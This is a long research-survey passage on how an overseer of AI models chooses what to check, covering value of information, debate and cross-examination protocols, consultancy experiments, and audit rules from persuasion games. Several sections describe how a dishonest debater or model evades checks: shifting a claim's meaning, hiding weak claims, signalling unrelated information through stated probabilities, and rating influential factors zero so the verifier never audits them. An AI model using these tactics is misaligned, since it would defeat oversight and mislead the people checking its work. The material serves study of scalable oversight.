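Choosing a check quickly gets harder to compute as the overseer plans more checks ahead. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that computing even the value of perfect information is NP-complete in decision problems with several steps, so an efficient method for all such problems is unlikely to exist. Looking one or two checks ahead is a practical compromise.

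### Whether models buy the right checks

If the overseer is itself a model, it may choose the wrong checks. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this with 324 scenarios in which a model works with unreliable partners. The instructions give all the probabilities and costs, so the best choice can be calculated exactly. In 74 of the scenarios, the model has two partners and can pay to test one of them before work begins, knowing that one partner may later be replaced. A test is worth its fee in 42 of these 74 scenarios, and no test is worth its fee in the other 32.

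| Model | Bought an unneeded test (of 32) | Skipped a useful test (of 42) | Made another error when a test was useful (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 | 2 |

The models bought 108 unneeded tests in 224 opportunities. Of these, 61 were worth nothing even before the fee, because no result could improve a later decision. Others had some value but cost too much. In one scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The test would reduce later expected losses by only 0.046, but six of the seven models paid for it.

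Skipping useful tests was less common, but several models missed useful evidence that came from ordinary work. In 15 other scenarios, the best first move has a slightly higher immediate cost but shows how reliable a partner is. For example, a model can reserve the routes suggested by two advisers, at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Relying on one shows whether that adviser's route works, while reserving both shows only whether at least one does. Over all three rounds, relying on one adviser first has an expected cost of 8.68, compared with 9.28 for reserving both. GPT-5.6 Sol made the better first move in all 15 scenarios, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. Sonnet readily paid for explicit audits in comparable scenarios, so it seems to have recognised the value of evidence mainly when the option looked like a test.

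Each model had only one attempt per scenario and no tools, so these results may understate what a model with a calculator could do. Better probabilities alone may not be enough. In a separate set of 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the correct probabilities at each step. In matched comparisons, Haiku avoided six of its earlier errors but made five new ones. An overseer could have a model estimate the probabilities and use ordinary code to calculate which check is worth most. Choudhury and colleagues' experiments with Twenty Questions also support using calculation rather than a model's own judgement.

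### Rechecking only where reviewers disagree

An organisation may also need to decide which model to rely on for a whole batch of work. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) studies a team that can release either a model's draft answers or the answers of a reviewer that has read the drafts. A model's accuracy when it answers alone can be a poor guide to this choice. Two models each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly on their own, but when they reviewed a third model's drafts, one ended with 762 correct answers and the other with 813. The weaker reviewer had changed 122 correct drafts into wrong answers.

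In their worked example, a draft answers a yes-or-no question. A review costs 1 unit, a verified answer costs 4, and the reviewer agrees with the draft three times out of four. If the team buys the review first and it agrees, the draft's answer and the reviewer's answer earn the same score whatever the truth is, so the team can stop. The team needs the verified answer only if the two disagree, so the average cost is 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2 units, half the cost of buying the verified answer straight away.

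For a batch of questions, the team calculates the largest lead each rival could still gain over the current favourite if every unknown answer favoured the rival. It stops checking once no rival's possible lead exceeds the number of correct answers the team is willing to give up. Suppose two reviewers disagree on two of four questions, and the first verified answer shows that reviewer 1 was right and reviewer 2 was wrong. Reviewer 2 can at best tie by being right on the other disputed question, so the team can choose reviewer 1 without checking it.

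This guarantee holds even if the team's probability estimates are wrong, because the team uses them only to decide which answer to verify next. Bad estimates can still waste money. The guarantee assumes that the verified answers are correct, and it covers only the batch in question.

Bui and Mai tested several rules for choosing which answer to verify next, accepting an option up to one percentage point worse than the best. The table shows how many answers each rule had to verify on average before it could stop. The targeted rule picks the answer that should most reduce the leads that rivals could still gain, while the entropy rule picks answers to reduce uncertainty about which option is best.

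| How the team chose the next answer to verify | 700 multiple-choice questions | 256 numerical reports |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 599.0 | 247.7 |
| At random among disagreements | 250.2 | 159.2 |
| Entropy rule | 250.6 | 154.3 |
| Targeted rule | 222.7 | 157.3 |

Most of the saving came from skipping questions on which the models all agreed. The targeted rule did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the entropy rule did slightly better on the numerical reports, so the experiment doesn't show that a decision-based rule always beats an information-based one.

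Checking only the cases where two procedures disagree can show whether one is more accurate than the other, but not whether either is good enough to use. In a study of 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore, two procedures gave different figures on only five. Rechecking those five showed that the procedures were equally accurate. Rechecking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight, because both made the same error on 35.

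### Putting a price on mistakes

Calculating the value of information requires someone to specify how bad each mistake would be. This is manageable for a routine patch but much harder for a safety evaluation or a research conclusion that other work will build on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people must sometimes set the losses by hand, and that their simulations leave out reputational damage and delayed effects. They warn that a badly chosen ratio of losses silently changes when the system acts and when it declines to act.

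An overseer that acts once risk reaches some threshold has already judged how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives a medical example. If a man would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an overseer that rejects patches once the chance of a bug reaches one in six is treating an accepted bug as five times as bad as a rejected safe patch. Stating the ratio openly at least lets other people challenge it.

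The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so losses of 100 and 20 give the same threshold as losses of 10 and 2. But in the second case the test run is worth only 0.72 units, far less than the 4 units it takes. The overseer therefore also needs to judge how much checking time is worth spending to avoid a mistake. A rough figure may be enough. With the 90% prior and a loss of 20 for rejecting a safe patch, the tests are worth running whenever the loss from accepting a bug is between about 65 and 1,220 units, so people who disagree by a factor of ten about the harm could still agree to run them.

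Even the right prices can leave problems if the person who pays for checks is not the one who suffers from mistakes. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with three kinds of patient. Treatment greatly helps the first kind, slightly helps the second and harms the third. Without AI advice, the doctor pays for diagnostic tests. When an AI identifies every patient of the first kind, the doctor stops testing the rest and leaves them untreated. The doctor is better off after counting the cost of testing, but the average benefit to patients falls by 17.6%. The paper proves that, for a broad class of checking costs, this harm cannot occur if there are only two possible states, the probabilities are accurate and the choices are optimal. The patch dispute has two states if exactly one model is right, but at least three if both might be wrong, and the proof does not cover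 that case.

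## Letting the opposing model choose what is checked

To choose a check by information gain, the overseer must estimate probabilities, and to choose by value it must also estimate losses. It could skip most of this work by asking model B, which says the patch has a bug, to show where the bug is. B has already read the code and has some reason for disagreeing with A. B also earns its reward only if the overseer accepts that reason, which gives it an incentive to show the most damaging evidence it can find.

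Letting B choose which step to check could save the overseer a lot of work. Suppose A defends the patch with an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. An overseer that checks steps in random order would need about 500 checks on average to find the error. If B names the wrong step, the overseer needs only one check and doesn't have to understand the other 999 steps. If B's objection is false, the check counts against B.

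### From questioning copies to pointing at a step

Barnes and colleagues developed cross-examination because free-form arguments between human debaters kept failing. They wanted judges to pick the right answer to a physics question more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The honest debater was supposed to narrow the debate to the flaw in the other's argument, but the dishonest one would ignore questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject. When the researchers limited each round to a single disputed claim, the dishonest debater could still shift what the claim meant.

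In one of their examples, a dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and supports this by saying that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". This claim is true if the range includes 5, but then the argument counts 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, only 7 is left and the claim is false. The debater can switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacks.

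Cross-examination originally meant questioning a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater plans to attack, so it can't adjust its answer to avoid the attack. The honest debater attacks the count of two if the copy says the range excludes 5, and the addition if it says the range includes 5. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues thought this helped in practice, but they did not report how much it improved judges' accuracy.

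In theory, this rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The proof assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows and can find a flaw in an exponentially large argument. Barnes and colleagues recognised that real debaters could not do this.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that require much less computation from the honest debater. The number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. However, the protocols cover only arguments that a person could have checked by reading them in full. The researchers have in mind documents such as legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but it would be too expensive to have experts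 read every draft a model produces in training.

In one of their protocols, A states where its reasoning stands at the midpoint, and B says which half contains the error. They repeat this with the chosen half until a single step is left for the overseer to check, which takes ten rounds for an argument of 1,024 steps. In the version with cross-examination, A writes out the whole argument at once and B names one step. The overseer reads only that step and the earlier ones it relies on. In both versions, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

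Halving has practical uses outside AI debate. *Verde* (2025) applies it to machine-learning programs that a client pays outside companies to run. If two companies return different results, they search by halving for the first point where their computations diverge, and a referee re-runs only that step. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that a protocol from the same family is in commercial use, where it gives competing providers an incentive to be truthful. In these cases a referee can recompute the disputed step exactly, but people differ on whether a contract clause is fair or a study is well designed.

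For such questions, the 2023 paper has A state how likely a person is to agree with each step. In its example, A reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. A says three in four people would see the flaw, and B challenges this. The overseer asks human raters, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. With this kind of protocol, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

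The number of raters does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can be very large. It depends on how much small shifts in people's judgements can change the conclusion. If a shift of one percentage point in those judgements can move the probability of the final answer by at most one point, the paper's formula gives about 20 million ratings to settle one challenge, because the overseer must detect errors as small as one part in 600 in A's stated probability. A better proof might reduce this number.

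### Debate query complexity

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little an overseer can read and still always reach the right verdict. They consider yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits (binary digits, not units of entropy), such as whether a patch has a bug. The debaters write messages in turn, and the overseer reads selected bits of the messages and the input. The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits the overseer must be able to read for the honest debater to be able to win whatever the other debater does. The messages can be any length.

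Suppose a computation could answer the question using s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. A says the answer is "no" and B says it is "yes". The debate then goes as follows:

1. A writes down the value of every gate, ending with the final answer.
2. B names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If A's final answer is "yes", B can simply point to that.
3. The overseer reads the number of the gate that B named, which takes log₂(s) bits.
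4. The overseer reads the value A gave for that gate and its two inputs, which takes three more bits, and checks whether they fit.

If the right answer is "no", A can write down the true values, and every gate will pass. If the right answer is "yes", A must get at least one gate wrong to reach "no", because the output would be "yes" if every gate were correct. B can find and name a wrong gate. The honest debater therefore wins in both cases, and the overseer reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits.

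For a computation with 1,024 gates, the overseer needs ten bits to identify the gate, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and three bits to check it, for a total of 13. Each doubling in size adds one bit to identify the gate, so a computation with about a million gates needs 23 bits. The overseer still makes only one check, on three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then extended this result to everything that debate can efficiently decide. Their main theorem is

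PSPACE/poly = the questions an overseer can decide by reading O(log n) bits.

PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long it takes. The suffix "/poly" means the computer may also use a limited amount of advice prepared in advance for each input length. O(log n) means the number of bits grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n.

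The proof that every problem in PSPACE/poly needs so few bits starts from the 2018 result that a judge limited to quick computations can settle any PSPACE problem by debate. The judge's computation in such a debate has at most about nᶜ gates, for some fixed c. In the new protocol, A writes out this computation instead of the overseer, and B points to an error. The overseer then reads about c × log₂(n) + 3 bits.

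The proof in the other direction starts with an overseer that reads only a × log₂(n) bits, for some fixed a. Even if each bit it reads determines where it looks next, there are only about nᵃ places it could look across all possible runs. The debaters can leave out everything else, and the overseer's whole procedure fits in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the advice.

The same kind of counting shows that the overseer must read at least log₂(n) bits if the answer can depend on any of the n input bits. For an input of a million bits, this minimum is around 20. The paper states in its conclusion that around 20 bits are enough for an input of that size, regardless of the problem's complexity, but by its upper bound a computation with a trillion gates could require up to 43, which is still a small number.

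An overseer that picks at random which bits to read does hardly any better. Even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time, it must read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits, so for the problems in the main theorem, the number of bits grows at the same rate as without randomness. Random choice often saves effort when nobody knows where to look, but here B always knows. The result is therefore not evidence against random checks when B might miss the error.

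### What the guarantee requires

The honest debater must be able to find the error. If B can tell that the patch has a bug but not where, it can't point to the bug and loses. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. The 2026 paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and lists as open questions whether its results hold for weaker ones and whether debates between real language models show the same logarithmic scaling. The 2023 protocols work with limited honest debaters, but require them to predict human judgements very accurately.

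For some arguments, B doesn't need to know exactly where the error is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that holds if most published papers support it. If A says that two thirds of the papers do, but the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers A cites must fail to support it. If B picks one of them at random, it has at least a one in four chance of picking a paper that doesn't support the claim.

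The oracle must also answer correctly, because the verdict depends entirely on its answer about one step. If the full test run settles the patch dispute, the verdict will be wrong 10% of the time, however well B chose what to test. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

Debaters can choose what else the overseer learns even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater in the 2023 protocol can slightly adjust the probabilities it states to convey information about an unrelated matter, with little effect on its chance of winning. The amount of information conveyed can grow with each round.

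### When an opponent picks the evidence

Who selects the evidence matters when people are the judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in experiments where a human consultant argued for an answer unopposed, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent might prevent this by presenting that evidence.

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether the opponent added anything. A recent remake added consultancy. The remake divides each image into 36 cells and shows only four of them to the judge, a small neural network. An agent that can see the whole image says what the image shows and tries to make the judge agree. In consultancy, that agent picks all four cells, while in debate it takes turns with an opponent that tries to lower the judge's confidence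 in the agent's answer.

The table gives results for a judge trained on random cells and then left unchanged while the agents searched for their best moves against it. The images showed digits, clothing and everyday objects. In the altered versions, the researchers removed simple statistical differences between the categories. The last column shows how often the judge was right when its predictions were averaged over all 58,905 possible choices of four cells.

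| Images | Random cells: judge correct | Consultancy: judge and agent correct | Debate: judge correct | Debate: agent correct | Average over all random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 90.4% | 89.9% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Digits, altered | 58.0% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 72.6% | 77.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Clothing, altered | 55.6% | 50.6% | 64.3% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
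| Objects | 39.3% | 40.9% | 42.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Objects, altered | 31.0% | 31.5% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 44.4% |

With four cells to show, debate helped the judge more than random selection on every set of images, and more than consultancy on all but the plain digits. On the altered clothing images, the judge did worse with the consultant's cells than with random ones, because the consultant could find unusual combinations of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong answer. Having an opponent made it harder to mislead the judge this way, and also made the agent more honest. The agent's own answer was right 5 to 23 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy.

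The agent's answers in debate were only about as accurate as the average over random choices. The opponent seems to have protected the judge from misleading evidence more than it helped the judge find decisive evidence. When the researchers trained a separate judge for each method and let it see the agent's answer, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Consultancy reached 94.4% on plain digits and 75.5% on altered clothing images, compared with 94.1% and 76.1% for the best form of debate. All these methods had the same budget of four cells and 1,296 candidate selections per image.

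These images are a limited test of cross-examination because they contain no chain of reasoning in which an opponent could point out a wrong step. Code, logic puzzles and mathematics are better tests.

### When a critic reviews the answer

In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with each solution and why. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the solver defended its own answer without a critic. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added more than 700 mathematics problems.

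Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. A judge that accepted every logic solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore score only 0.38, even though it would be right 60.8% of the time.

| Task | Solver and critic / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
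| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
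| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Full debate beat consultancy by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight rows, and raised plain accuracy in those rows by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. In one of the five, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 on mathematics with debate and 0.68 with consultancy. It also scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer, so debate only avoided the harm done by letting the solver argue its own case.

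Where debate helped on code and logic, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. The critic gave the judge something specific to examine, such as an input on which the program would fail. Almost all of the benefit came from the first critique, and full debates led to the same verdict as single critiques in 94% to 99% of cases. Letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference in preliminary tests. The gain on code fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge had a simpler prompt.

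In some transcripts, the judge just summarised the objection instead of checking the work. Among the sampled transcripts in which the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict on code, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. The judges in the three successful code and logic pairings checked the work themselves in at least 91% of the sampled debates.

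The June update casts some doubt on how much that checking achieved. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, so this gap doesn't prove that the judge trusted the critic blindly. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from judges simply adopting the opinion of a better-informed critic. An overseer that could run the program on the input where the critic says it fails would depend less on that opinion.

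A commenter on the update objected that this was not really adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree with the solver. Elasky and colleagues agreed. They chose this format to make the comparison with consultancy fairer, but it means the experiment tests a reviewer giving its honest opinion rather than an opponent that gains by winning. They also did not train any models on the judges' verdicts. Debaters trained to win might get better at finding errors, or they might learn which objections a judge will accept without checking.

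## Committing in advance to a partly random rule

A debater that knows how the overseer picks its checks can adjust its argument to avoid them. If the overseer always checks the claims that model A presents as most important, A can put its weakest claim in a passing remark. Economists study the same problem in tax audits, insurance claims and job interviews, and they treat the checking rule as a move in a game. The overseer first commits to a rule, which means announcing it and sticking to it, and the other side then chooses what to claim. The rule's value depends on how well it works after that response.

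Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit, goes only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can't audit every claim, and applicants can take the chance of an audit into account when they decide what to report. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use this example to introduce a general model. An agency sets the chance of an audit for each kind of report, and applicants respond in the way that is worst for the agency. Lying loses money on average if

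chance of an audit × penalty > extra payment from lying.

If a lie would bring in an extra $800 and the penalty is $4,000, the agency has to audit just over 20% of such reports. Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the overall pattern of reports before it sets its audit rates. They assume, among other things, that each applicant is too small to affect the pattern, so the result may not carry over to a dispute with only two debaters.

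### The L-principle

An overseer may be unable to threaten a penalty. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who can only accept or reject a request. A speaker knows several facts and wants the listener to accept, whatever the facts are. The listener hears the speaker's claims, checks at most one fact and decides. The best rule for checking and deciding minimizes the chance of a wrong decision, given that the speaker says whatever makes acceptance most likely.

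In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a worker only if the worker did well in both of two previous jobs, but has time to interview only one of the previous employers. Consider three possible workers: one did well in both jobs, one only in the first, and one only in the second. The L-principle states that, under any rule, the chances of a wrong verdict for these three workers add up to at least 1. The proof is short:

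1. The worker who did well in both jobs makes whatever claim works best under the rule. The employer responds, perhaps at random, by checking the first job, the second job or neither.
2. If the employer then rejects this worker, that is a mistake.
3. If the employer checks the first job and hires, a worker who did well only in the first job could have made the same claim and passed the same check. Hiring that worker would be a mistake.
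4. If the employer checks the second job and hires, the same is true of the worker who did well only in the second. If the employer hires without checking, both of the unsuitable workers could get in.
5. Every possible response therefore produces a mistake about at least one of the three workers. The probabilities of the responses add up to 1, so the three chances of a mistake add up to at least 1.

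The three workers form an L on a grid with one job on each axis. The employer can't eliminate mistakes but can choose how to spread them among the workers.

With two facts, though, the listener can keep the chance of a mistake to at most 1/3. Let d be the probability that the request is justified. A listener who rejects everything is wrong with probability d. A listener who tosses a coin to decide which fact to check, and accepts if the claim about it is true, is wrong with probability at most (1 − d)/2, because a speaker with an unjustified request must lie about at least one of the two facts. The listener can choose the rule with the smaller of these two values, which is never above 1/3.

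### When a coin toss beats every fixed rule

Suppose a system is safe to deploy if at least two of its three safeguards work. Each safeguard works with probability one half, independently of the others, so there are eight equally likely cases. Model A always says the system is safe, and the overseer can test only one safeguard. An example in the 2004 paper has the same structure.

Under the random rule, A names two safeguards that it says work. The overseer tosses a coin to decide which one to test, and accepts if that one works. The best fixed rule is to accept if A can show that safeguard 1 works or that safeguard 2 works.

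| Safeguards that work | Right verdict | Expected mistakes, coin toss | Mistakes, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1 case) | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Only safeguard 1 | Reject | ½ | 1 |
| Only safeguard 2 | Reject | ½ | 1 |
| Only safeguard 3 | Reject | ½ | 0 |
| Two or three (4 cases) | Accept | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 8 cases | | 1½ | 2 |

The random rule is therefore wrong 3/16 of the time and the fixed rule 1/4 of the time. By the L-principle, neither figure can be lower. Each case with exactly two working safeguards forms an L with two of the cases in which only one works, which gives three inequalities. Adding them gives a total of at least 3. This total counts each case with one working safeguard twice, and no case more than twice, so the mistakes must add up to at least 1½. A fixed rule gets each case either right or wrong, so it must make at least two mistakes.

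The coin toss helps because A doesn't know which of its two claims the overseer will test. A can be sure of passing only if both are true, so the overseer learns something about two safeguards from one test. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) describes randomness in this setting as a verification device.

The same paper shows that randomness has no value when the speaker chooses the evidence and the listener only decides whether to accept it. Suppose the listener accepts some evidence with a probability between 0 and 1, and consider the cases in which the speaker would present evidence accepted with the lowest such probability. If at least half of these cases, weighted by likelihood, deserve acceptance, the listener does no worse by raising that probability to the next level. Otherwise, the listener does no worse by lowering it to zero. Repeating this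 step removes all the randomness without adding mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly find that in debate, a randomised overseer does no better in the main case if both debaters are able.

A fixed rule can still look arbitrary. In another example from the 2006 paper, a listener should accept if at least three of five facts support the speaker, but the speaker can present only two. A listener who accepts any two supporting facts is wrong in 10 of 32 equally likely cases. The listener can instead divide the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accept only if both supporting facts come from the same group. A speaker with at least three supporting facts can always present two from the same group, and the listener is wrong in only four cases.

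### When a fixed rule is better

Suppose there are two scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the listener should accept if they add up to at least 1. Under a random rule, the speaker reports both scores, and the listener tosses a coin to choose which one to check and accepts if that score was reported truthfully. Half of all requests are unjustified. In each of these, the speaker can report one score truthfully and exaggerate the other, and half the time the listener will check the truthful one and accept. The rule is therefore wrong 1/4 of the time.

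The listener does better with a fixed threshold, accepting whenever the speaker can show a score of at least 2/3. This rule makes a mistake if the first score reaches 2/3 but the total is too low, if the second score does but the total is too low, or if the total is high enough but neither score reaches 2/3. Each case has a probability of 1/18, so the overall probability of a mistake is 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein use the L-principle to prove that no rule, random or fixed, can do better.

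Here a high score is good evidence by itself, so the listener can rely on it without testing whether the speaker is honest about the other score. The 2004 paper proves that some fixed threshold rule is optimal for two equally distributed scores of this kind if higher scores always favour acceptance and a mixture of two unjustified cases is never justified.

Randomness can help a lot when one fact means little without the other. In one example, a judge should release a suspect if two witnesses contradict each other, but has time to investigate only one of them. If each witness could have given any of ten accounts, with all 100 pairs equally likely, choosing which witness to check at random leads to an average of five mistakes per 100 pairs, while the best fixed rule leads to nine. But if the judge should release the suspect only when the accounts match, random checking leads to 45 mistakes,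 while never releasing the suspect leads to only ten. An overseer therefore needs to know how the facts determine the verdict before it can tell whether randomness will help.

### Tests with people

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had students play a version of this game. A sender saw two cards, each worth 1 to 9, and told a receiver what they were. The receiver looked at one card and accepted or rejected the hand. The sender earned a point for every acceptance, while the receiver earned one for accepting a hand worth at least 11 or rejecting a lower one. Half of the 192 students played a variant in which the sender chose which card to show.

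Senders told the truth about only 19% of bad hands. When a bad hand included a 7, 8 or 9, senders usually reported that card truthfully and exaggerated the other. When a sender claimed a good hand with two different cards, receivers checked the higher claim about 65% of the time, and no receiver checked it every time.

Burdea and colleagues calculated how well several rules would have performed against these senders. The last column of the table adds a calculation, based on the rules of the game, for senders who know the rule and exploit it as fully as possible.

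| Receiver's rule | Right verdicts against the actual senders | Right verdicts against senders who exploit the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always reject | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Check a random card; accept if the claim about it is true and the sender claims a good hand | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Check the higher claim; accept on the same conditions | 83.1% | 75.3% |
| Check the higher claim; also require that card to be at least 7 | 84.8% | 81.5% |

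Random checking did worse than checking the higher claim, even against senders who exploit the rule. This fits the theory, because the game is close to the example with two scores, where a fixed threshold is best. The result doesn't show how well random checks would work in cases where, in theory, they are better. The actual senders faced receivers who checked the lower claim about a third of the time, so they might have lied differently against a fixed rule.

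The receivers in this experiment could not commit to a rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the receiver can, in principle, do just as well without commitment, because there is an equilibrium in which the receiver still wants to follow the optimal rule after the sender has spoken. But Burdea and colleagues point out that the game has many other equilibria that are worse for the receiver, and theory does not predict which one people will play.

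Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, show how a sender can benefit when the receiver has made no commitment. Suppose a product has three attributes, only one of which is good. A buyer who checks one at random finds the good one a third of the time. If the seller names the two best attributes and the buyer checks one of those, the chance rises to a half, and if the seller names only the best, it rises to 1. Although the buyer knows what the seller is doing, following the advice and buying if the checked attribute is good is still an equilibrium at some prices. At the highest such price, the buyer does no better than by checking an attribute at random. An overseer that commits to its own way of selecting checks can refuse to follow such advice.

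### Letting the sender set the odds

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, found a random rule that can reveal everything from a single check. For example, a company wants to know a job candidate's skill in mathematics, x, and in coding, y, but can test only one. The candidate wants the company to believe that the total, x + y, is as high as possible. The company asks the candidate to state the ratio x/(x + y) and uses the answer as the probability of giving the mathematics test. It then works out the untested skill from the test result and the stated ratio.

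Suppose the candidate's skills are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding. The honest ratio is 0.75. If the company tests mathematics and finds 0.6, it infers 0.2 for coding. If it tests coding and finds 0.2, it infers 0.6 for mathematics. Either way, it gets the correct total of 0.8.

If the candidate says 0.5 instead, the company will assume that the two skills are equal. A mathematics test leads it to believe the total is 1.2, and a coding test leads it to believe 0.4. Each happens half the time, so the average is still 0.8. For any stated ratio p between 0 and 1, the average impression is

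p × (x/p) + (1 − p) × (y/(1 − p)) = x + y.

Exaggerating one skill makes the company more likely to test it, which exactly cancels the benefit. The company doesn't need a prior over the candidate's skills. It doesn't need to commit to the rule either, because after hearing an honest ratio it expects to learn the same thing from both tests.

On average, the candidate neither gains nor loses by lying. A candidate who dislikes risk will prefer the certain 0.8 to a gamble between 0.4 and 1.2, and Carroll and Egorov prove that the rule still works in that case. But if the candidate will get the job only if the company believes the total is at least 1, the candidate does better by lying, because honesty guarantees rejection and the gamble succeeds half the time.

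With two skills, full learning is possible only if appearing to have both is worth no more than the sum of what each would be worth alone. This condition fails when the skills are complements, meaning that one is of little use without the other. Suppose the candidate's reward depends on the weaker of the two skills. A candidate who is good only at mathematics would then want to appear good at both, and the company can prevent this only by always testing coding. To stop a candidate who is good only at coding, it would always have to test mathematics, and it can't do both.

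This seriously limits the rule's use in disputes between models. When every step of an argument must hold, the steps are complements, because one correct step is worth little if another is wrong. A debater rewarded only if the overseer accepts its side is also in the same position as the candidate who needs a total of at least 1. The rule seems better suited to graded judgements, such as how much each of several sources supports a conclusion.

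### How checking important claims can reward hiding them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to language models in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026). A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input, or factor, influenced its answer. A factor might be a number in a mathematics problem or a paragraph of a source text. A verifier checks a factor by changing it three times and recording the share of those changes that alter the answer. The model's loss is the squared difference between its rating and that share.

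If a factor's true influence is Δ and the model rates it p, the expected loss from a check is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/3.

The first term is zero if the model is honest. The second is noise from having only three trials, and the model can't reduce it by changing its rating. So if the chance of checking each factor is fixed, the model does best by being honest.

Suppose the verifier checks each factor in proportion to the importance rating the model gives it. If a factor changes the answer half the time and the model rates it honestly, the model has an expected loss of 0.083 whenever the verifier checks it. If the model rates the factor zero, the verifier never checks it and the model loses nothing. Adding a bonus for every reported factor that the verifier checks creates the opposite problem, because the model can then gain by exaggerating factors that had no influence.

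Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chooses the ratings with the best expected score, using data from 4,000 answers by real models.

| How the verifier chose factors | Rated zero despite having influence | Exaggerated | Rated truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| In proportion to the ratings, with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Independently of the ratings | 0% | 0% | 100% |

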